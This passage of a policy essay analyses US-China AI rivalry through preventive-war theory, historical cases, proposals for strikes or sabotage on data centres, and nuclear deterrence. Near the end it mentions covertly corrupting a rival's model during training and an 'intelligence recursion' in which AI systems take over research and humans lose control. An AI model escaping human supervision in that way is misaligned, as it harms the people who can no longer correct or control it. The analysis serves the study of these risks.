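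Domestic politics also affects whether governments agree to verification. Coe and Vaynman think the security trade-off explains much of the resistance, because each side refuses the intrusive inspections that would satisfy hawks in the other country. But according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. A change of government in Washington or a succession in Beijing could therefore make a new agreement possible as well as endanger an existing one.

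Technical checks help least with a promise not to exploit a lead. Inspectors can count chips and test models, but they cannot observe what a future president will decide. Unless the checks also prevented the United States from gaining a decisive advantage, Beijing would still have to judge who might control that advantage and whether anyone could stop them from using it.

Either government could also expel the inspectors or switch off the monitors, much as Russia stopped inspections under New START. The other side would at least notice, and could treat this as a warning. The warning's usefulness would depend on how long the first state then needed to build a dangerous system. Two years would give its rival time to resume its own development or negotiate, but two weeks might be too short to prevent the first state from gaining a lead, and the warning might provoke the rival to attack.

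## Power transitions, preventive war and regime type

A state whose rival had expelled its inspectors might launch a preventive attack to stop the rival from finishing a dangerous system. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that a government thinks is about to happen, as when Israel struck in June 1967 at Egyptian troops massing in the Sinai. Bombing a half-built data centre would be preventive, because the data centre would not yet be a threat.

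Some political scientists argue that democracies do not fight preventive wars. If they are right, China has less reason to fear that the United States would attack to keep its lead in AI. But a sudden rise in American power might also tempt China to strike first. American democracy would help prevent such a strike only if it made China less afraid.

### Whether the challenger or the leader attacks

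A. F. K. Organski's power-transition theory, first published in 1958, predicts that the challenger will start the war. The strongest state sets up an international order that suits itself and its friends. Peace lasts while that state is far ahead, because weaker states cannot win and the leader already has what it wants. A state that dislikes the order may fight to change it once it is nearly as strong as the leader. When Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in 1980, they found that the leading powers had fought major wars against each other only when one was overtaking another, and even then only about half the time.

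In preventive-war theory, the attacker is the declining leader. Levy sums up its reasoning as "better now than later".

The First World War fits both power transition theory and preventive war theory. Germany was a dissatisfied challenger to Britain, and its generals also feared decline. They were confident that they could beat Russia on its own for years to come, but thought that by 1917 they might lose to Russia and France together. Levy writes that German leaders wanted war in 1914 but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. A government that wants a preventive war may try to provoke its rival into acting first, so that the rival gets the blame.

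The theories have different implications for AI. Suppose the United States has 100 units of power and China has 90, and advanced AI is about to raise the American figure to 200. In Organski's theory, the jump makes war less likely because China would fall far behind. In preventive-war theory, the months before the jump are the most dangerous because China can still fight on nearly equal terms.

Power transitions and preventive war also call for different promises. A leading state can satisfy a challenger by giving it more say over the rules, such as international AI standards. A rising state has to promise to hold back once it is stronger. The United States already leads and may be about to rise further, so it might have to do both.

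### What makes a declining state more likely to attack

Most declining states do not attack. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a fight. Levy sets out the conditions that strengthen the preventive motive:

- **Size.** The stronger the rival will become, the more the declining state will have to concede later.
- **Permanence.** A state that expects to recover can wait. In the mid-1930s Britain thought Germany's gains would be temporary, which Levy considers critical to its policy of appeasement.
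- **Speed.** A fast shift leaves less time to rearm, find allies or negotiate. Leaders also treat speed as a clue to how far the rival will eventually pull ahead.
- **Thresholds.** A small shift can provoke an attack if it gives the rival an important new ability. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, but Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because the Trans-Siberian railway would let Russia project far more power in East Asia.
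- **Expected hostility.** A rival's growth is more frightening if the two states already have a territorial dispute or expect to fight.
- **Lack of alternatives.** Israel's leaders were more inclined to attack Egypt after its large purchase of Czech arms in 1955 because they had failed to get weapons from France or the United States.

Preventive war is more likely when there are only two great powers, because a declining state then has fewer potential allies and less reason to fear that a third power will take advantage of its losses in a war. The AI race resembles this case because it has only two leading competitors.

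A forecast of sudden and lasting American superiority would meet most of these conditions for China, and the territorial dispute is over Taiwan. China's best alternative to war is to catch up, but Washington is making that harder by restricting China's access to chips and the copying of American models. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a worrying precedent. Levy introduces Dale Copeland's argument that trade restrictions threatened to cut Japan off from resources it badly needed, so its leaders chose a desperate war over continued decline. Levy treats this as an important exception to the rule that weaker states rarely start preventive wars. But China is much less dependent on American chips than Japan was on imported oil, and its nuclear weapons protect it from the worst consequences of falling behind.

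A declining state also has to consider what it would lose by attacking. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". A state considering a limited strike must ask how the target would respond, whether the strike would work, and how soon the target could rebuild.

For example, suppose a rival's new weapon would do the declining state 2 units of harm a year, and a strike would delay the weapon by three years. The strike would prevent 6 units of harm but carry a one-in-ten chance of war. If the rival is weak and a war would do 20 units of harm, the expected harm from war is 2 and the strike looks worthwhile. If the rival is a peer and a war would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 10 and the strike is not worthwhile. An autocrat who faced no political penalty for striking would therefore attack the weak rival but not the peer. A democratic leader who faced a penalty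 of 3 units at home would make the same choices. The two leaders would decide differently only when the expected harm from war was between 3 and 6.

### Schweller's claim and Levy's objection

Schweller (1992) makes the strongest version of the argument for democratic restraint in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, writing that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. His claim concerns great powers facing a serious challenger. He surveyed the historical record, studied several cases in depth, and found that every great power that started a preventive war, from Sparta against Athens to Nazi Germany against the Soviet Union, was non-democratic. Declining democracies instead accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending partly on whether the rising state was also a democracy.

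Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War*, divides Schweller's explanation into two parts. The first is the burden on citizens, who must accept taxes and deaths before anyone has attacked them. If the war succeeds, the leader cannot prove that waiting would have been worse, so voters may not reward the leader at the next election. The legislature can also block a war that the public does not want. The second part is moral. Schweller expects citizens of liberal states to be repelled by killing large numbers of people on the mere assumption that their own future safety requires it.

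The American diplomat George Kennan thought a preventive war required secret deliberation and quick decisions, which the separation of powers made impossible.

Levy thinks the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars is too strong, even for wars against states of similar strength. He finds it plausible that democracies are less likely to fight them, but wants researchers to test this. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 is a difficult case for Schweller's argument because Israel was a democracy and fear of Egypt's new weapons was an important motive. Israel planned the attack in secret with Britain and France, so three democratic governments managed the secrecy that Kennan thought impossible in Washington.

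Schweller's defenders could reply that Israel was not a great power and had other reasons to fight. But Levy says he can think of no war in which the preventive motive was enough by itself. If other motives disqualify a case, researchers can explain away nearly any preventive war by a democracy, but they must also exclude many of the wars that Schweller attributes to autocracies.

### What democracies have done

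Democracies have often used force to stop a weaker state from becoming more dangerous, but they have usually held back against a peer.

| Rising rival | Strength compared with the democracy | What the democracy did |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1936 | Weaker than Britain and France together, but growing fast | Britain and France did not fight |
| Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954 | A peer on land, behind in nuclear weapons | The United States rejected preventive war |
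| China, 1963 to 1964 | Much weaker | The United States considered a strike but did not attack |
| Iraq, 1981, and Syria, 2007 | Weaker | Israel destroyed a reactor in each country |
| Iraq, 2003 | Much weaker | The United States led an invasion |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Much weaker | The United States bombed nuclear sites, then used force again |

In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany that treaties required him to keep demilitarised. Britain and France could probably have driven them out. In later work that Levy describes, Silverstone argues that their leaders feared a preventive war would lack legitimacy at home and leave Europe unstable. The concern about legitimacy supports Schweller's argument, but an autocrat could also have worried about instability or expected Germany's gains to be temporary. Democratic politics also hindered the alternatives to war.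 Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, later told the House of Commons that campaigning for rearmament would have lost him an election.

The Soviet bomb is the closest historical parallel to a race for advanced AI, since the United States had a nuclear monopoly and knew it would end. President Truman rejected preventive war, and in 1950 the air force suspended the head of its Air War College for publicly advocating an attack. But in 1953 President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state in a memo whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the most favourable moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war the following year, partly on moral grounds and partly because the Soviet army would probably have overrun Western Europe.

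Moral objections are easier to see in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When Kennedy's advisers discussed a surprise air strike on the Soviet missiles, his brother Robert compared it to Pearl Harbor. Kennedy chose a blockade instead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the blockade still risked nuclear war. They suggest that a government might accept similar risks to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI.

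The debate about China's bomb was mostly practical. In 1963 Kennedy's envoy sounded out Khrushchev about acting together against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one a month later. A State Department analysis had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. The Soviet Union considered bombing China's nuclear sites in 1969 and also held back, although its leaders did not face voters.

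Domestic obstacles can matter little when the target is weak, as Israel's strikes show. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor three weeks before an election that Prime Minister Menachem Begin narrowly won. It destroyed the Syrian reactor in 2007 but did not publicly admit it for more than ten years, so voters had little chance to judge the decision. The benefits of such strikes can be temporary. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack on Osirak pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme.

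The Iraq war of 2003 is a harder test of Schweller's mechanism, because Americans debated it openly for months. President George W. Bush spoke of pre-emption, but most supporters of the war accepted that the threat was not immediate. Even so, 77% of the Senate and 69% of the House voted to authorise force. Silverstone found that opponents in Congress most often objected that there was no imminent threat, so the moral argument influenced some votes. But nearly everyone who made it was a liberal, and a sizable number of other liberals voted for war. Most of the public disliked preventive war in the abstract, but a majority supported the war in Iraq.

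Silverstone attributes American support for the Iraq war mainly to fear that terrorists would get Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. His later work suggests that American attitudes to preventive war have changed over time. This fits a 1959 observation by the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought Americans would support very bold action only when they were very angry or very frightened. He thought a sudden rise in a rival's capability would not frighten them enough, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a weak state's suspected weapons did. Public debate also failed to correct the central mistake, which was the belief that Iraq had an active nuclear weapons programme.

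In June 2025, the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites. Within a week, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution that would have required approval for further attacks. The United States used force against Iran again in 2026, which suggests that the first strikes had not resolved the conflict. In March of that year, the fighting spread to the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, where Iran bombed Amazon data centres, so data centres have already become military targets.

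These cases contradict any general claim that democracies do not use preventive force. They do not refute Schweller's narrower claim, because Iraq, Syria and Iran could not threaten the attacker's position as a leading power. But that claim rests on few cases. The clearest are Britain facing the United States around 1900, Britain and France facing Germany in the 1930s, and the United States facing the Soviet Union after 1945. If every declining power, whatever its type of government, had a one-in-five chance of attacking a peer, all three cases would still end without an attack about half the time.

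### Which country would see itself as declining

Which country expects to decline depends on the forecast.

| Forecast | Who expects to decline | Purpose of a preventive attack |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is about to gain a large and lasting lead | China | To prevent an American monopoly |
| The United States has advanced AI and China is about to catch up | The United States | To preserve the monopoly |
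| A Chinese laboratory makes a surprise breakthrough | The United States | To prevent a Chinese monopoly |
| Both have advanced AI, but China slowly gets more from it | The United States | Weak motive, since there is time to adapt |
| AI has little effect on military power | Neither, as far as AI is concerned | None |

The first forecast should worry China most, but its leaders may not believe it. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about strategy, finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious threat in the medium term. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans get there first and then copy them.

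If Chinese leaders think this way, they have little reason to attack, whatever kind of government the United States has. But public evidence shows only part of what they think, and their views could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues expect the danger to be greatest if a state could see that its rival's AI systems had begun to improve themselves at an accelerating rate.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, provide the most systematic analysis of the problem. They consider four variables:

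- the nature of the expected shift in power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- how much those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including extreme demands that it might make once it is stronger

Burdette and Demelash apply these to three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version, reaches the same conclusion.

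This seems reasonable. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, while one that already has AGI knows what the technology can do. AGI might also make an attack easier. But the finding weakens the hope that American democracy will reassure Beijing. If current trends continue, the United States will get AGI first and have a monopoly to preserve. China would then have to fear an American attack while it was catching up, as well as American domination if it failed to catch up. An American promise not to exploit a lead would therefore have to include a promise not to attack Chinese laboratories to protect that lead.

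In the RAND version of the research, the odds of an attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change is rapid and the first state's lead lasts. Clark (2025) points out in *Import AI 430* that informing leaders about powerful AI could therefore make them more willing to use force. Attempts to persuade governments to show restraint face the same problem. A government that learns how dangerous advanced AI could be may support a joint limit, but it may also become more afraid of losing the race.

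### The proposal to consider strikes on Chinese data centres

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He wanted officials to consider options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyber-attacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive strikes before the system was complete.

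Stokes asked the government to prepare for such a decision but did not call for an immediate attack. He wrote that officials would have to work out which buildings to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. At an event the following week, he said agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes on data centres could start a war between two nuclear-armed powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb them over how China might use them in future.

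Timing a strike would also be difficult. Israel could see a reactor being built and attack before it started up. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that AI has no such obvious threshold for an attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war. The CNAS report itself accepts that AGI might not arrive at a single, observable moment. It also says that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, since the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. If that took years, the United States would have time to respond in other ways.

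One of those ways is theft. The report recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer AGI technology if China gets it first, though Stokes admits that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to collect technological secrets. In Levy's terms, this would give the United States an alternative to war. Espionage could also reduce China's motive to attack if it allowed Chinese laboratories to catch up.

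### Whether democracy prevents an attack or reassures a rival

American democracy probably makes a deliberate, full-scale war against China less likely, because a president would find it hard to hide the preparations or justify the enormous losses. But a president is unlikely to present an attack on AI facilities as a full-scale war. A few missiles or a cyber-attack could look more like Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor than a world war, even though China is a peer of the United States. Congress did not stop the American strikes on Iran, and a cyber-attack could remain secret.

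Fear could also weaken normal procedures. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises that simulated a national security crisis involving AI. Players who believed that the first country to act would gain an advantage favoured aggressive measures that would bypass the usual processes of government. People in an exercise do not face voters or real casualties, so they may be bolder than actual officials. But if officials did act this way, Schweller's argument would be weaker, because it depends on institutions having time to object.

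American democracy might not reassure China if China were the one falling behind. Schweller predicts that declining authoritarian states will prefer preventive war. The United States overtook Britain peacefully around 1900, but Britain was also a democracy, so the case offers little evidence about how China would react.

A specific American promise not to attack Chinese AI facilities might be somewhat more credible than a general promise not to exploit a lead, because bombing a data centre would be an obvious breach. But if the promise did not cover cyber-attacks, it would leave out the kind of attack that is easiest to deny.

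Beijing can also see that American democracy has not protected every country from American attack. The United States attacked Iraq and Iran but not the Soviet Union, which, unlike them, could have done terrible damage in return. If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage, China might be in the same position as Iraq and Iran. Past American restraint towards equals would give China little reason to expect restraint once it was no longer an equal.

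## How the expected costs of conflict change the answer

The Soviet Union did not have to rely on American promises, because a war would have done the United States terrible damage. The damage a state expects from a war also affects how strong a promise it needs. A declining state that expects a war to ruin it will put up with a lot of doubt about what its rival will do later.

### What changes when war costs more

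In the worked example of a rising state, two states dispute something worth 1 a year, or 10 in all, and the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to jump from 0.4 to 0.8. Fighting would cost the declining state 3, and the promise was credible only if the rising state's leader would lose about 2.2 by breaking it. Now change nothing except the declining state's cost of war, w:

1. Fighting now is worth 6 − w to the declining state.
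2. Waiting brings it at most 1 this year, so the promise has to supply the other 5 − w in later years.
3. Next year's benefits count for 0.9 of this year's, so by next year the promised payments must be worth (5 − w) ÷ 0.9.
4. If the declining state could still gain something by fighting after the shift, the rising state would have to pay that much anyway. The penalty only has to cover the rest.

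| Cost of war to the declining state | Value of fighting now | Promised payments, valued next year | Value of fighting after the shift, if positive | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, but its leader feels only 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

The leader's penalty hardly changes between the first two rows. When war costs only 1, the declining state can still threaten to fight after the shift, which secures 1 of the 4.4 it needs. When war costs 2, the declining state needs a smaller promise but can no longer make that threat, so the penalty must cover nearly the same amount.

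Once the cost of war exceeds 2, further increases steadily reduce the need for domestic credibility. At a cost of 5, the declining state will wait even if it expects to get nothing after this year, so peace no longer depends on whether voters or a legislature would punish a broken promise. But the declining state ends up with a tenth of what was in dispute.

A very costly war also removes a restraint on the rising state. Suppose war would cost the declining state 4. If the rising state stopped racing and its chance of winning stayed at 0.4, it could keep 8 and give the declining state 2. If it raced without a believable promise, the declining state would attack, and the rising state could expect at most 4. The threat of preventive war therefore makes racing a bad idea. If war would cost the declining state 5, it will no longer attack, so the rising state gets 9 whether it races or not. Any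 further benefit from racing, such as faster economic growth, would then be enough reason to race.

In the last row of the table, the declining state's leader gets all the gains from a war but feels only half of the damage, which is a political bias of two. The penalty rises back to 2.8, higher than in the original example. How strong a promise Beijing needs from Washington therefore depends partly on how much a Chinese leader would personally suffer in a war. If the United States were the declining state, an accountable president would feel more of the damage and be less likely to attack. A weaker promise from China would then be enough, but China would also have less reason to fear an attack if it raced ahead.

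### Whether AI would end nuclear retaliation

A nuclear war between the United States and China would cost far more than any war in the table, as long as each could still retaliate after a surprise attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that advanced AI will not remove this ability to retaliate. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could test the plan in advance. The target could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks or choose its moves at random. Even a perfect missile defence would not rule out retaliation, because a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities.

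Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win. North Korea's population is about 2% of China's and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

If Fearon is right, advanced AI would shift power less than people fear. Suppose it raised the rising state's chance of getting its way from 0.4 to only 0.5, with the cost of war back at 3. After the shift, the declining state could still gain 2 by fighting, but it needs 2.2. A penalty of about 0.2 would make up the difference, and even the weak penalties that voters seem willing to impose might be that large.

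Nuclear weapons protect some interests much better than others, though. Fearon expects AI to help states seize marginal territory, and thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, similarly argue that a country with AGI could start proxy wars with little fear of nuclear retaliation. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The threat of nuclear retaliation might therefore prevent the conquest of China or the United States without making promises of restraint in smaller conflicts any easier to believe.

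Others think AI could defeat nuclear deterrence altogether. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can defeat its rivals in other ways but still fears their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer fears them. AI might locate every mobile missile launcher, make missile defence work, or make the oceans "transparent" so that submarines could not hide. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure about this, partly because nuclear weapons are simple and isolated from computer networks, and because water limits how far useful signals can travel.

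A state that feared losing its deterrent would probably try to restore it. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Either change would make attacking that state more dangerous, but would also make accidental nuclear war more likely.

Mueller replies to Fearon that leaders act on what they believe about AI. In the version of the example in which AI barely shifts power, a penalty of 0.2 is enough only if the declining state knows the shift is small. If its leaders mistakenly expect the rising state's chance of winning to reach 0.8, the penalty must be the original 2.2. The World Economic Forum (2018) quotes Edward Geist, a nuclear specialist at RAND, warning that AI "might make people think they're going to lose if they hesitate". Geist later argued that a successful disarming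 strike may be beyond any computer, so this fear could be dangerous even if it is mistaken.

Fearon agrees that a leader is unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike in cold blood, but he worries about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. The US government could follow this advice, but large claims attract investment, so AI companies have an incentive to make them.

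### Threatening sabotage instead of war

Because a threat to start a ruinous war is hard to believe, some strategists favour threatening something less destructive. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to gain a strategic monopoly through AI, its rival would damage the project before it succeeded. The rival would begin with espionage and covert tampering, perhaps corrupting a model during training. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyber-attacks, then missile strikes on data centres or power stations, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

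Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat exists already. Nobody can reliably defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and a large underground one would take three to five times as long to build. They suggest that governments agree not to fortify their data centres, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to let rivals inspect them, so that ordinary commercial projects are not mistaken for a bid for dominance.

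The earlier example of a limited strike shows why sabotage is tempting. The strike would prevent 6 units of harm, but it was not worthwhile because a one-in-ten chance of a war with a peer that would do 100 units of harm meant an expected harm of 10. If a covert cyber-attack caused the same delay with a one-in-fifty chance of war, the expected harm would be only 2, so a leader who would never choose a war against a peer might choose sabotage.

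If China could reliably disable an American project, it would have less need to trust an American president. Accountability would still affect what happened next, however. Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and puts a rough probability on each, given that the earlier ones are true:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%)
- it then sabotages American projects enough to delay them by at least six months (60%)
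- the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%)

Together these give about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow American AI as the theory predicts. Delaney thinks the United States might back down because its government will still be accountable to a public that cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. Democracy would then help restrain the race by making the United States more responsive to a Chinese threat, even if nobody believed American promises. But he adds that backing down could look weak, so hawks might prevail.

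Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that sabotage may not deter a state determined to race. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. If sabotage had a 70% chance of working, a state that kept racing would still have a 30% chance of success, while one that stopped would have none. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a state little reason to stop unless the saboteur would also attack something else.

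In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence quickly might also be able to block the attack. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because each side could retaliate after being attacked, making it pointless to strike first. MAIM instead requires both sides to be ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence.

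In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the danger comes from the race itself, since governments will be tempted to attack threatening projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They argue that even a failed threat would help, because the racer would have to spend money protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack. Inspections could eventually supplement espionage and sabotage, and the threat of sabotage would help enforce any agreement.

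Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about what should trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an obvious red line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest using the moment when AI systems begin to design their successors without human help as the trigger. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, which would leave time to respond. They also point out that vague threats can work, since nobody has tested how large a cyber-attack on the American power grid would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation.

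The critics make a good case that sabotage would be a poor way to hold back a rival for decades. But a government could find a single cyber-attack attractive even without a stable system of deterrence, so Hendrycks and Khoja may still be right that sabotage will happen.

A promise not to sabotage would be hard to enforce at home. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which would help hide an attack. If the victim could not tell sabotage from bad luck, voters in the attacking country would not know there was a breach to punish. Mueller points out that an attacker may attempt an attack that takes few resources even when it will probably fail, and that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. But he thinks attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage.

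Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, starts from the view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and protect its society and data centres against attacks and accidents. Mazarr accepts that the promises would be too weak alone because the countries trust each other so little. The other measures would make attacks less rewarding, so less would depend on the promises. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience, and say explicitly that their strategy does not restrict the pace of progress.

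Resilience may prevent an attack without preventing a race. As Mueller notes in the earlier collection, a country cannot make itself as safe as possible from attack while staying vulnerable enough to reassure its rival. If China could no longer disrupt American data centres, it would have to rely more on an American promise not to exploit a lead.

### Whether voters mind a war without casualties

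*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* explains that democratic leaders have to persuade voters that the benefits and chances of victory justify the casualties and expense of a war. If AI lets a country fight without risking its soldiers, a president may have less persuading to do. The technology would make less difference to an autocrat who already had little to fear from public anger about casualties.

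Suppose a leader will exploit a lead unless the penalty for doing so is at least 2.2. A president would lose 2 because of American deaths and 0.4 because voters disliked the broken promise, so the president keeps it. An autocrat would lose only 0.5 from deaths and 0.2 from the broken promise, so the autocrat breaks it. If machines replace the soldiers, only the penalty for breaking the promise remains, which is 0.4 for the president and 0.2 for the autocrat. Both leaders then break the promise, so the democracy loses its advantage.

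Lower risks to American forces have already weakened a legal restraint. Government lawyers argued that the 2011 air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because it put few American forces in danger. An AI-designed cyber-attack could put no American forces in danger.

It is less clear that voters are more willing to support an attack simply because it puts no soldiers at risk. Earlier studies found that Americans supported military action more when it involved drones. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, asked whether using drones to reduce the risk to soldiers encourages war. But people who read that a leader has chosen drones may also infer, for example, that the conflict would be unusually dangerous for ground troops. Their answers may then reflect such assumptions as well as the weapon.

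In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) repeated and extended the research in three experiments. They told people that the weather had determined whether the attack used drones or ground troops, so people could not infer anything about the danger or the leader's strategy from the choice. Support for the attack was the same in both cases. This is good evidence against the simple idea that voters will back any war fought by machines. But a single attack puts far fewer soldiers at risk than a war against China would, so removing the casualties might affect support much more in a large war.

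Unmanned weapons can also make it easier to avoid escalation. In a 2016 survey experiment, CNAS asked whether people would be more willing to put a drone in danger than a piloted aircraft, and whether other countries would be more willing to shoot one down. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have found it harder to hold back if Iran had killed a pilot.

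Public opinion about military AI depends on what the technology does. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six uses of military AI. These ranged from advice on non-lethal decisions to weapons that kill without human control. People supported non-lethal uses more than lethal ones, and their support fell as the machine gained more control. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

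This gives some support to the understanding Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 on human involvement in major military operations, but such opinions would do little to deter sabotage. An AI-assisted cyber-attack on a data centre might kill nobody, so it would avoid the use of AI that people object to most. Jungherr and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use more. They suggest that some people may see military AI as a necessary response to danger. Warnings about AI could therefore increase support for an arms race among some of the people they frighten.

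Opposition to autonomous weapons may also depend on the target. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that American experiments often describe attacks on terrorists, which may make the weapons look more popular than they are. Voters who would accept using them against terrorists might object to using them against a nuclear-armed country that could retaliate. These voters' restraint would then come partly from the risk of retaliation, and would weaken if AI reduced that risk.

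### The cost of war and the cost of racing

Racing can cause harm even if nobody attacks. A hurried developer may release a dangerous system, help someone build a biological weapon or lose control of its own AI. These harms affect promises of restraint differently from the costs of war.

| | Promise not to build | Promise not to exploit a lead |
|---|---|---|
| War becomes more costly | The rival is less likely to attack, so the racer has less to fear | Easier to believe, if the rival can still retaliate |
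| Racing becomes more costly | Easier to believe, because racing is less attractive | Little changes once the leader has a system it can control |

In the earlier RAND example of a race, a country gained 2 by accelerating while its rival stayed cautious, before subtracting the harm from accidents and other causes. If that harm is 0.5, a penalty of 1.5 is needed to keep the country cautious. If the harm is 1.5, a penalty of 0.5 is enough, and above 2 no penalty is needed as long as the rival is cautious too. A larger danger can therefore reduce the penalty that voters or a legislature would need to impose.

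In that model, racing by either country harms both. If each country's reckless development harmed only itself, and the harm were 3, a country that stayed cautious while its rival raced would get 4, compared with 3 if it raced too. It would hold back whatever its rival did, so it would not need to believe any promise. Promises matter more when accidents cross borders, as a loss of control or an engineered disease might.

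Greater resilience could either weaken or strengthen the incentive to race. RAND argues that a country which loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with accidents. That makes losing less frightening and gives countries less reason to race. But a country that expected to recover easily from its own accidents might also take more risks. If resilience cut the harm from 3 to 1 and changed nothing else, a country would again gain by racing alone.

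The greatest harm from racing could come from what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over all AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and human supervisors might not keep up. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was defeat. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought scientists should accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

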